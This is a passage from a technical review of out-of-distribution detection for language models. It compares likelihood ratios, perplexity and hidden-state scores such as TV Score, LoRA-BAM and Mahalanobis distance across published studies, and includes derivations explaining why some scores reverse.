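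Multiple-choice questions narrow the output further, since every answer is A, B, C or D. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on one school subject at a time and used seven others as out-of-distribution data. They report that perplexity barely detected the questions from other subjects. The distance computed from the question did about as well as TV Score, probably because the questions still differ between subjects even when the answers are the same.

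### Following the activations through the layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. TV Score, short for trajectory volatility, measures how unevenly the activations move from one layer to the next. To compute it, one averages the activations over the answer's tokens at each layer $l$, then calculates the Mahalanobis distance $f_l$ of that average from the averages for the training data. With $L$ layers, the score is the mean change in distance between neighbouring layers:

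$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|f_l - f_{l-1}\right|.$$

If the distances for one answer are 10, 11, 12 and 12, the changes are 1, 1 and 0, and the score is their average, 0.67. If another answer's distances are 10, 14, 9 and 15, the changes are 4, 5 and 6, and the score is 5, so the second question looks less familiar.

The score can distinguish identical answers to different questions because the activations depend on the question as well as the answer's tokens. In Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that the activations changed little between layers up to about the 20th. After a few more layers, they stabilized for MultiArith problems but kept changing considerably for out-of-distribution ones.

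They also try to prove that these paths are more likely to differ when all answers end in the same region. The proof compares the probabilities that the volatilities of two answers are not exactly equal. For continuous activations, that probability is 1 whether or not the endpoints coincide, so the proof does not establish the claim, and the support for TV Score comes from the measurements.

On Llama-2-7B, the score performed strongly on four of the near sets, with false positive rates between 13% and 17% at the 95% threshold, but its rate on AddSub was 83%. A smoothed version of the score was even less consistent. It improved the far results for GPT2-XL but reduced the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on the near sets from 0.926 to 0.570, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of five smoothing settings.

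TV Score was also a poor predictor of whether an answer was correct. On Llama-2-7B, its average Kendall correlation with correctness was about 0.16 for both near and far sets, compared with perplexity's 0.07 for near sets and 0.05 for far sets.

### Medical questions and boxes around activations

Some hidden-state scores need only the question. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general model, on questions from medical entrance exams. They took their out-of-distribution questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, using 100 from each of five subjects. Anatomy, biology and nutrition were the subjects near medicine, and law and computer science were the far ones.

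The fine-tuning used LoRA, which adds layers that each compress their input to a short vector (32 numbers in this model) and then expand it again. The monitor uses the short vector because the added layers should contain what the model learned about its new domain. It clusters the vectors for the training questions and draws a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value in every dimension. It then widens the boxes until they accept 95% of a separate set of in-distribution questions. A new question counts as foreign if its vector falls outside every box.

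A Mahalanobis detector instead fits one ellipsoid around all the training vectors. If the vectors form two separate groups, the ellipsoid also covers the empty space between them, which separate boxes can exclude. A foreign question that falls in that space could be mistaken for a familiar one.

Wu and colleagues also changed the fine-tuning. They added a penalty that pulls the vectors for a question and a rewording of it closer together, so that the monitor is less likely to reject a familiar question in new words. With this change, the detectors rejected the following shares of questions:

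| Questions | LoRA-BAM | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded medical (in-distribution) | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| Anatomy (near) | 55% | 25% | 17% |
| Biology (near) | 58% | 49% | 41% |
| Nutrition (near) | 91% | 35% | 26% |
| Law (far) | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Computer science (far) | 84% | 77% | 81% |

Cosine similarity here measures the angle between a question's vector and the average training vector. All three detectors reject most of the far questions, and LoRA-BAM does clearly better on anatomy and nutrition. The difference on biology is less certain because, with 100 questions per subject, chance moves a rate near 50% by about five percentage points.

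The label "foreign" is questionable for anatomy, since one would expect a medical entrance exam to cover it. If a monitor accepts nearly half of the anatomy questions, some of those acceptances may therefore not be mistakes.

The altered fine-tuning seems to matter more than the boxes. Without it, the widest boxes that Wu and colleagues tested rejected 22% of anatomy questions, 55% of law questions and 9% of the reworded medical questions. The Mahalanobis detector on the same model rejected 24%, 81% and 6%, so it was better on all three. A developer using a model that someone else fine-tuned in the usual way would therefore not get the results in the table.

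Wu and colleagues did not compare their monitor with any likelihood score. They could easily have added the question score, because switching off the LoRA layers turns the fine-tuned model back into the base model.

### Early tests on models from 7 to 65 billion parameters

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) compared hidden-state scores with scores based on output probabilities, using the first LLaMA models, with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. The models classified sentences by generating a label such as "positive". For the near test, the study divided the banking requests in CLINC150 into two halves by type of request and treated one half as in-distribution and the other as foreign. For example, a request to transfer money might be in-distribution and a question about a balance foreign. The study did the same with travel requests.

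Their two likelihood-type detectors used only the first token of each familiar label, not the probability of the whole text. Confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any of these tokens. The energy score combines the tokens' raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. Both are closer to the perplexity of a very short answer than to a likelihood ratio.

The hidden-state detectors used the activations for the last token of the input. One was the Mahalanobis distance and the other the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. These are the AUROCs for confidence and cosine distance:

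| Model | Banking, confidence | Banking, cosine | Travel, confidence | Travel, cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 0.720 | 0.891 | 0.584 | 0.887 |
| 13B | 0.739 | 0.903 | 0.639 | 0.922 |
| 30B | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.650 | 0.928 |
| 65B | 0.823 | 0.956 | 0.739 | 0.976 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.978 |

Without fine-tuning, confidence improved mainly at the largest size, where it still performed worse than cosine distance did with the smallest model. The energy score showed much the same pattern. Larger models were not consistently better on the far tests, where the result for confidence on film review sentences rose from 0.905 to 0.939 between the two smallest models and then fell to 0.776 for the largest.

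Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model raised confidence more than using a model nine times as large, probably because a model that has not learned the labels is unlikely to start its answer with one. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the larger models, so it is unclear whether size would still help after fine-tuning.

They think cosine distance works well because LLaMA's activations spread out in many directions. They measured this spread by the average cosine similarity between pairs of sentences, which on CLINC150 was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa. If the activations for every sentence point in nearly the same direction, the angle between any two carries little information.

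This can't be the whole explanation. Without any fine-tuning, RoBERTa's cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.998 with 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, the same as LLaMA-7B's. After full fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance also matched or slightly beat the cosine distance on three of the four tests. Cosine distance had a clear advantage with little data. With one example of each class, it reached 0.905 on banking requests, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5 because the variation within a class can't be estimated from one example.

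### The practical choice

A developer can compute a likelihood ratio without any of the original training questions. This matters for models like law-chat, which people can download without the training data. Hidden-state scores need in-distribution examples to establish what familiar activations look like. Both methods also need some familiar questions to set a threshold, but these can be new questions from users.

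Most hidden-state scores keep only summary statistics of the activations, so storage is a weaker objection to them than it sounds. In Llama-2-7B each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so a full Mahalanobis distance needs a table of about 17 million numbers per layer, or about 2 gigabytes for all 32 layers. A simpler version that keeps only the mean and variance of each dimension needs about one megabyte. TV Score probably uses the simpler version, since 360 training problems are too few for the full one and the amount of computation that Wang and colleagues give grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The likelihood ratio, by contrast, may need a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model unless the developers used LoRA.

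A better argument for likelihood is that it requires fewer design choices. The designer of a hidden-state detector has to choose a layer, a way to combine tokens and a measure of distance without seeing the foreign questions. These choices can decide the result. Hofmann and colleagues applied four detectors to the same summariser's activations, and the detectors' AUROCs on CNN/Daily Mail articles ranged from 0.543 to 0.975. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near data, and that a corrected version raised AUROC by up to 15% on DNA sequences. Likelihood scores also require a choice, but only among four ratios.

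Compressing the model can also affect the activations. When Liu and colleagues stored LLaMA-7B's weights with 8 bits per number instead of 32, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on a far test fell from 0.991 to 0.955. The AUROCs of the likelihood-type scores fell too, which is a reason to recalibrate either kind of detector after compression.

The first advantage of hidden-state scores is speed. A model computes activations for the question before it writes anything, so a monitor like LoRA-BAM can reject the question with almost no extra computation. Among the likelihood ratios, only $S_q$ can be used before the model answers, and it often failed on maths and law questions. TV Score is a hidden-state score without this advantage, because it uses the activations for the answer and, like $S_a$, can only be computed after the model has written one.

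Hidden-state scores have also usually been more accurate, both on summaries and on the near questions in these studies. TV Score's lead of 0.33 over perplexity on the near arithmetic problems is too large to be due to sampling error. But most of these comparisons were with perplexity or confidence, not the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio matched a hidden-state method on newsgroup posts but was less accurate than one that had class labels on CLINC150. Scoring the MultiArith and medical models with all four ratios would be a fairer test and would require no further training.

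A developer can also use both kinds of score together. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that adding perplexity and hidden-state detectors to a safety classifier raised its average recall from 39% to 45%. Each detector then needs a stricter threshold, because two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of familiar questions can together wrongly flag up to 10%.

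## The whole pretraining corpus as the reference

The in-distribution data have so far been fairly narrow, such as maths problems or BBC articles. A general model learns from a vast mixture of web pages, papers, code and other text, so an out-of-distribution question is one unlike anything in that mixture. If nobody has fine-tuned the model, there is no pair of models to compare, leaving only the raw likelihood of the question, usually expressed as perplexity.

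Hofmann and colleagues point out three difficulties in testing detectors on large language models. Developers often keep the training data secret. The data are so broad that texts clearly outside their distribution are hard to find. Training also has several phases, so it is unclear which data count as in-distribution. A chatbot may learn first from web pages and later from example conversations, and a user's question can be typical of one but not the other.

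### Unfamiliar text and unpredictable text

Perplexity depends on familiarity, but also on how predictable a text is in itself. Suppose texts come from a source with distribution $s$. Their average negative log-probability under the model is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim s}\log p_\theta(x) = H(s) + \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the source, is the unpredictability that would remain even with a perfect model. Only the second term measures how badly the model fits the source.

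Suppose familiar poems have an entropy of 3.5 per token and a misfit of 0.1, while unfamiliar tax forms have an entropy of 1.5 and a misfit of 0.8. The poems then have a perplexity of about 37 and the forms about 10, so judged by perplexity, the forms look more familiar than the poems. Perplexity is a fairer measure of familiarity when the texts have similar entropy, such as different wordings of the same request.

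### Different wordings of one request

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, compared wordings in this way to find out why some instructions to a model work better than others. When they asked OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, to sort news articles by topic, one wording gave an accuracy of 40.9% and another 71.2%. They suspected that a model does better with wordings that resemble its training data.

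They wrote a few instructions for each task and expanded them to about 100 or more by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into other languages and back. They then computed the perplexity of each instruction together with its input, averaged over the same 1,000 inputs for every instruction so that the choice of inputs could not affect the comparison. The table gives the correlation between perplexity and accuracy for OPT and for Bloom, a multilingual model of about the same size. A negative value means that more familiar wordings, those with lower perplexity, gave higher accuracy.

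| Task | OPT | Bloom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Most of the correlations have the expected sign, but they range from strong to none. Instructions for translating single words gave more consistent results, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.48 for OPT in all nine languages. Part of this came from quotation marks, since instructions that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and also worked better. Among those instructions alone, the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.38.

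Choosing instructions by perplexity raised average accuracy only slightly. The three wordings with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten ones by 1.8 percentage points on average with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, but Bloom's accuracy on AG News fell by 12.5 points.

Gonen and colleagues could not confirm that the low-perplexity wordings were common in the training data. They searched OPT's data for the 108 AG News instructions and found only nine of them word for word, which was too few to analyse.

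### Perplexity and counts in open corpora

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, had a better way to check, because the developers of the OLMo models publish their training data. For each of a set of simple true and false statements, they counted how often each of its six-token sequences occurs in that corpus, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. This measure had a correlation of −0.69 with OLMo 7B Instruct's perplexity on the statements, so statements made of common sequences tended to have lower perplexity.

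That figure comes from only 12 data points. Each point is the average for the whole collection after one kind of change, such as added typos. Several points seem to differ only in how much noise the researchers added. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to −0.9. The result supports a link between perplexity and familiarity but does not show how well perplexity ranks individual questions.

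Haller and colleagues also published averages for the 57 subjects of MMLU, with perplexities from Llama 3.1 8B. Across the subjects, the correlation between perplexity and the count measure is about −0.59. (Llama's training data are not public, so the counts come from OLMo's.) But question length affects these results too. The five subjects with the longest questions have a mean perplexity of 6.8, and the nine with the shortest have a mean of 15.5. Perplexity corrects for the number of tokens, but the later tokens of a long question are easier to predict because they have more context. A question can therefore look out-of-distribution just because it is short, whereas uncorrected likelihood makes long questions look out-of-distribution.

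The best evidence about individual texts comes from Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, are about 800 gigabytes of public text. They compared passages from the training data with passages that the Pile's creators had held back, using the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Then they repeated the test with only those held-back passages that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. These are the AUROCs for the model with 12 billion parameters:

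| Source | All held-back passages | Low overlap only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ArXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.574 |

Perplexity barely separates ordinary held-out passages from training passages, but it separates them better when the held-out passages share little wording with the corpus. Subject and style stay roughly the same within each row, so this tests familiarity more directly than comparing maths with law does. The test is still imperfect because passages full of unusual names or formulas share little wording with any other text and would be hard even for a perfect model to predict.

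### True and false statements

Haller and colleagues mainly asked whether a language model still distinguishes true statements from false ones when the wording becomes unfamiliar. They changed the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reversing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French or Spanish. For each changed set, they trained a new small neural network to tell true from false using the language model's activations, because they wanted to test the activations rather than how well one network works on new data.

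The networks for Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the unchanged simple claims. The separation weakened as the average perplexity of the changed statements rose. The table gives the slopes of straight lines fitted to these results, with standard errors.

| Model | Simple claims | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
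| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

Across ten models and four datasets, 38 of the 40 slopes are negative. Haller and colleagues conclude that the decline occurs in every model, but for Gemma 3 4B none of the four slopes clearly differs from zero. They also call the slopes standardised. With a single predictor, a standardised slope cannot go below −1, so a value of −5.30 must be in some other unit. The slopes can therefore show which models decline faster, but not how many points AUROC falls for a given rise in perplexity.

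It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity causes the decline. A typo raises perplexity, but it can also remove information from a statement by making a name unreadable. Translation does not have this problem, and it sharply weakened the separation between true and false statements in the model's activations without measurably raising perplexity. A detector based on perplexity would therefore have accepted the translated statements.

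Comparisons between subjects show a different pattern. High-school US history has a low perplexity of 6.3 and a steep slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering has a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. The slope for electrical engineering may be shallow partly because its separation started at only 0.64 and had little room to fall.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to accuracy across subjects. Llama 3.1 8B answers 90% of the marketing questions correctly but only 33% of the college mathematics questions, even though the marketing questions have a higher perplexity (15.4 versus 6.5). Over all 57 subjects, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy is about +0.39, whereas Gonen and colleagues mostly found a negative correlation when they compared wordings of one task. Maths questions are hard even though their language is predictable. A single perplexity threshold for all subjects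 would therefore reject many marketing questions that the model can answer and accept maths questions that it can't.

### A small model and five foreign collections

Hofmann and colleagues tested detection directly, using the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia and treating the Pile as the in-distribution data. The out-of-distribution texts came from the message board 4chan, companies' annual reports, articles about long COVID, hospital records and Twitter. The model generated no answers, so the perplexities are those of the texts themselves. The table gives AUROCs.

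| Foreign texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4chan | 0.6505 | 0.3527 | 0.8797 |
| Annual reports | 0.4832 | 0.5472 | 0.6809 |
| Long COVID | 0.8951 | 0.7550 | 0.9179 |
| Hospital records | 0.8586 | 0.7567 | 0.8644 |
| Twitter | 0.9922 | 0.9786 | 0.9908 |
| Mean | 0.7759 | 0.6781 | 0.8667 |

On average, perplexity came second of five methods, behind AP-OOD and ahead of the Mahalanobis distance and two other hidden-state scores. The gap between the top two is smaller at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts, where perplexity wrongly accepts 59% of the foreign texts on average and AP-OOD 56%. Neither would be a dependable filter at that setting, except for Twitter.

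Perplexity detects the annual reports no better than chance, probably because companies use much the same legal and financial phrases every year. Such text has low entropy, so it can have an ordinary perplexity even if the Pile contains few reports. Tweets are informal and full of names and abbreviations, which raises their perplexity. They are also short. Cutting the familiar texts to the same length would show how much of the near-perfect detection of tweets is due to length.

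Pythia-160M has less than a thousandth of OPT's parameters, and the effect of using a larger model is unclear. A larger model fits its training data better, which should lower the perplexity of familiar texts. But it also predicts unfamiliar English texts better, which could lower their perplexity just as much.

Duan and colleagues provide some evidence from the same family of models. They compared Wikipedia articles from the Pile, which date from before March 2020, with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The second column of results uses the difference between Pythia's loss and that of StableLM, another general model, with 3 billion parameters.

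| Pythia's parameters | Loss alone | Difference from StableLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 million | 0.643 | 0.602 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.653 | 0.705 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.667 | 0.754 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.675 | 0.788 |
| 12 billion | 0.680 | 0.796 |

With loss alone, a model 75 times as large gains less than 0.04, so for this one kind of shift the smallest model is a reasonable guide to models of up to 12 billion parameters. It is a weaker guide to current chatbots, which learn from far more text and whose probabilities change during further training on conversations.

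The difference in loss is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, averaged over tokens, with an unrelated general model in place of the base model. So a ratio can be computed even for a model that nobody has fine-tuned, and it clearly helps the larger models here. StableLM may have an advantage because it is newer and could have learned from more recent text. Duan and colleagues chose it by experiment, after finding that most other reference models worked poorly. A developer would need foreign examples to choose a reference model this way.

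### This kind of text or this exact text

Researchers also use perplexity for membership inference, which means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. This matters in copyright disputes and for finding test questions that the model was trained on. A new Wikipedia article in the usual style resembles the training data, so an out-of-distribution detector should accept it, but a membership test should report that it was not in the training data.

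In Duan and colleagues' main test, perplexity was almost useless for telling training passages from held-back ones. Across the Pile, its AUROC was 0.502 with the 160-million-parameter model and 0.513 with the 12-billion-parameter one. The best of the five methods on the largest model used the difference between its loss and StableLM's, and had an AUROC of 0.558. Duan and colleagues suggest that perplexity does poorly because the models train on most texts only about once, which leaves little trace of any single text, and because the held-back passages share much of their wording with the training data.

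Earlier studies had reported AUROCs above 0.7 on pretrained models. Duan and colleagues suspect that some of this success came from comparing older training texts with newer ones. Their own Wikipedia test made such a comparison, and the newer articles shared only 13.9% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. They could not reproduce the earlier set-ups, so they leave open how much of the success the age difference explains. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the release of the models they tested. In all six, a classifier that used only word counts, without running the language model, detected strong differences between the supposed training texts and the others. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, likewise suspect that such differences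 between samples explain why results vary so much between studies.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that attacks that use more compute can work on pretrained models, but that their overall success is limited and does not always increase with model size.

An out-of-distribution score should detect differences in date or topic, so a membership test flawed by such differences can still be a valid test of detection. But perplexity is not evidence of whether a model has seen a particular question. The word-count classifier would also be a useful check on detection tests. If it separates tweets from the Pile as well as perplexity does, the near-perfect score on Twitter is little evidence that the language model adds anything.

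Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) that membership inference works when it combines evidence from many documents. Combining documents should also help detect a new kind of text, and far fewer should be needed. If the texts are independent and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, averaging the scores of 25 later Wikipedia articles would raise the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.99. For exact membership, where the AUROC for a single document is 0.513, reaching even 0.90 would take about 1,500 documents. A developer could therefore use average perplexity to notice that a new group of users is asking unfamiliar questions, even where perplexity is too weak a signal to classify a single question.

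## Why a score separates in one case and reverses in another

With PIQA as the foreign questions, the conditional score $S_{a\mid q}$ was almost perfect for a maths model and almost perfectly reversed for a law model. The equations below follow from the definitions and show how such a reversal can happen. It is harder to say why it happened with these models, because Zhang and colleagues published how well each score ranked the questions, but not the scores themselves or the answer lengths. The explanations for particular models are therefore mostly inferences, though several would be easy to test.

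### What a log ratio measures on average

For two distributions $r$ and $p$ over the same texts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_x r(x)\log\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The divergence measures how badly $p$ fits texts from $r$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If $r$ produces "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and $p$ gives each a 50% probability, the divergence is 0.37.

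Now let $r$ be the distribution that some group of texts comes from, such as the questions of one kind of user. As in the calculation for perplexity, each model's average negative log-probability is the entropy of the texts plus the model's misfit, and the entropy cancels in the ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\theta'})-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

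The average log score is negative if the fine-tuned model fits the texts better than the base model, and positive if it fits them worse. A likelihood ratio therefore tends to work when fine-tuning improved the fit to in-domain texts more than the fit to out-of-domain texts, and to rank texts backwards when the opposite happened. The equation applies to questions, answers scored alone and whole question–answer pairs, but it describes only averages. AUROC also depends on how widely the scores spread within each group, so the averages suggest the direction of a ranking but do not determine its quality.

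### Answers that the fine-tuned model wrote itself

For the conditional score, the texts are the fine-tuned model's answers to one question $q$. If the system samples an answer from that model's unmodified probabilities, then $r$ is $p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)$ and the first divergence is zero. The average log score is then $-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\big)$, the result given near the start.

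The less fine-tuning changed a model's answers to a question, the higher that question's conditional score. This works for a model that learned only maths, provided that fine-tuning changed its answers to other questions less than its answers to maths questions. If it changed them more, the ranking reverses.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma concerns texts from two different sources, but the fine-tuned model writes the answers to both in-domain and out-of-distribution questions, so the lemma does not ensure that the conditional score separates them. The score compares how much fine-tuning changed the model's answers to each kind of question, and no theorem guarantees that the change is larger for in-domain questions.

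The same sampling also limits how often the score can be high. The average of $S_{a\mid q}$, without the logarithm, is at most 1 because it is a sum of base-model probabilities. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $S_{a\mid q}$ reaches a value $c$ is at most $1/c$, so for any question, a log score above 3 has a probability of at most 5%. A developer who sees many log scores well above zero should suspect that the answers did not come from the distribution in the denominator.

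This can easily happen with MetaMath, which Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained with a fixed prompt that introduces each question as an instruction and tested with a version that also asks it to think step by step. If someone generates an answer with that prompt but scores it after the bare question, the answer comes from a different distribution than the one used to score it, and the limit no longer holds.

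The decoding method also affects the score. Yu and colleagues tested MetaMath with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, while Zhang and colleagues define the answer as a sample and give no further settings. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the base model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The average log score of a sampled answer is −0.08, but greedy decoding always picks the first answer, which has a log score of +0.41.

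A question's score can therefore be positive with greedy decoding even though its average over samples is negative. The difference is small if the fine-tuned model is nearly certain, because the log score cannot exceed the answer's negative log-probability under that model. For a 100-token answer where each token has a probability of 0.99, the log score is at most about 1.

### Long and short answers

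The divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\big)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid q,a_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,a_{<t})\big),$$

where $a_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$ and $T$ is the answer's length. If fine-tuning changed the predictions by 0.2 per token, an answer of 10 tokens has an expected log score of −2 and an answer of 100 tokens has one of −20. With the same change per token for every subject, the score would simply rank questions by the length of their answers, and short answers would look foreign.

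This could explain the law result. The expected answer to a CaseHOLD passage is one clause or sentence, while a chat model may answer a question about a household task with several sentences of advice. At a divergence of 0.2 per token, a 30-token legal holding scores −6 and a 100-token household reply scores −20, so the legal passage looks more foreign. The order would be correct only if the divergence of the household reply, which is the foreign one, were below 0.06 per token.

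The results for the three foreign sets fall in the order this explanation predicts. A typical SQuAD answer is a name or a short phrase, a BoolQ answer may be a yes or no with a reason, and a PIQA answer is practical advice. For the conditional score, the law model's AUROCs on SQuAD, BoolQ and PIQA were 0.39, 0.13 and 0.0045, and the medical model's were 0.58, 0.35 and 0.25.

The medical model's results are also hard to explain this way. PubMedQA's reference answers are yes, no or maybe. If medicine-chat answered in one word, its in-domain scores would be close to zero and the reversal should be stronger than in law, but it is weaker. Either medicine-chat wrote longer answers than law-chat did, or fine-tuning changed its medical answers more per token. Counting the tokens in the saved answers would show whether medicine-chat's were longer.

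Dividing each log score by the number of tokens would remove this effect of length, but it can also create new errors. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Answer | Tokens | Divergence per token | Expected log score | Average per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal holding (in-domain) | 30 | 0.30 | −9 | −0.30 |
| Law model's reply to a foreign question | 150 | 0.15 | −22.5 | −0.15 |
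| Worked maths solution (in-domain) | 150 | 0.20 | −30 | −0.20 |
| Maths model's reply to a foreign question | 20 | 0.30 | −6 | −0.30 |

The total ranks the pair backwards for the law model and correctly for the maths model, while the average does the opposite. So averaging might fix the law result but ruin the maths result. If the AUROC of 0.0045 stayed near zero after averaging, length could not be the main cause of the reversal.

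### Other reasons why foreign answers changed more

The law model's training data may have directly changed how it answers general questions. MetaMath was fine-tuned only on maths problems, but law-chat may have been trained on the general instructions that Cheng and colleagues mixed into their legal texts. If so, part of its fine-tuning taught it to answer the kind of question that counts as out-of-distribution in the test. The study by Cheng and colleagues also includes legal models trained without these instructions, and scoring one would show how much the instructions matter.

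The uncertainty about the right base model also matters here. AdaptLLM's own model card for *law-chat* lists the chat models under LLaMA-2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 trained for conversation. If Zhang and colleagues put plain Llama 2 in the numerator, the ratio also reflects features from conversation training, such as a polite opening or a numbered list of steps. These features should appear more often in an answer to a household question than in the missing clause of a court opinion.

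This would also explain why the reversal is weaker in medicine. PubMedQA's items are real questions, so a chat model answers them in its conversational style too, and conversation training lowers the scores of both in-domain and out-of-domain questions. Replacing plain Llama 2 with LLaMA-2-Chat in the numerator would test this explanation quickly, since both models are public.

Length, general instructions and the wrong base model all shift the conditional score in the same direction. More than one of them may contribute, and the AUROCs alone cannot distinguish their effects.

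### Training loss on questions

The question score $S_q$ does not use a generated answer, so it needs a separate explanation. With MetaMath, its AUROC was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight tests against SQuAD and BoolQ, and between 0.97 and 0.99 in all four against PIQA. Zhang and colleagues say that questions are often too short and uninformative for the ratio to work on them directly.

Brevity cannot fully explain the reversal. A score with too little information should have an AUROC near 0.5, whereas 0.05 is a strong signal in the wrong direction. PIQA's items are also short, and the score detects them almost perfectly. In the earlier tests, requests to a voice assistant averaged about seven words, and the ratio reached an AUROC of 0.994.

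In those tests, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the requests themselves. MetaMath is different. Yu and colleagues trained it to maximise

$$\sum_{(q,a)}\log p_{\theta'}(a\mid q),$$

where $a$ is a worked solution. The sum contains the probability of each solution given its question, but not the probability of the question. The model read 395,000 questions as context, three times each, and nothing in the training rewarded it for predicting them. Its $p_{\theta'}(q)$ is therefore not an estimate of the distribution of maths questions. It is whatever remained of the base model's estimate after the researchers had updated all the weights for another purpose.

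However, many of the solutions repeat parts of the question. In one of the study's examples, the solution's first sentence, about packs of beef, is almost a copy of the question's first sentence. Training on such solutions teaches the model to predict sentences from maths problems, but mostly by copying them after it has already read them. This helps little with predicting the question itself, which comes first and has no earlier text to copy.

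$S_q$ is unreliable because $p_{\theta'}(q)$ is untrained, but this does not explain why the score reverses. The reversal may come from question length. Suppose that fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at predicting any question, lowering the log-probability by 0.1 per token. A maths word problem of 60 tokens would then have a log score of +6 and a foreign question of 12 tokens would have one of +1.2, so the maths problem would look more foreign. Averaging per token would remove the reversal, but both questions would then score 0.1, so the score still would not separate them.

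On this account, a PIQA item of 12 tokens must have lost more than 0.5 per token to score above the maths question. Nothing in the training objective obviously explains such a loss. The question score also detected PIQA well with the law and medical models, which suggests that the cause is PIQA's text. PIQA's items often state a practical goal, such as keeping a cut apple from turning brown, instead of asking a question. Training on thousands of questions might lower the likelihood a model assigns to such phrasing. PIQA also supplies two possible solutions for each goal. If the scored text included them, the items would be longer, and a small loss per token would add up. Rescoring the items with the goals rewritten as ordinary questions would test the first explanation, and rescoring them without the solutions would test the second.

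Which tokens the loss covered is less clear for the law and medical models. Cheng and colleagues call their method continued pretraining, which normally means a loss on every token. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024), a later paper that uses their templates, states that it keeps the usual pretraining settings and computes the loss on all tokens. This is only indirect evidence, and it concerns the ordinary models. For the chat versions, the team turned the texts and exercises into conversations, and developers who train on conversations often exclude the user's messages from the loss.

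The medical model's results fit either possibility. Each text in the medical data begins with the paper's title, which is the same kind of sentence as most PubMedQA questions. A loss on every token would therefore have trained the model to begin a text with such a sentence. A loss on answers alone would also have included the titles, because they were the answers in the summarisation exercises. If the scored question was the title without the abstract, the training and test text matched very closely, and $S_q$ had AUROCs of 0.90 or more on all three foreign sets.

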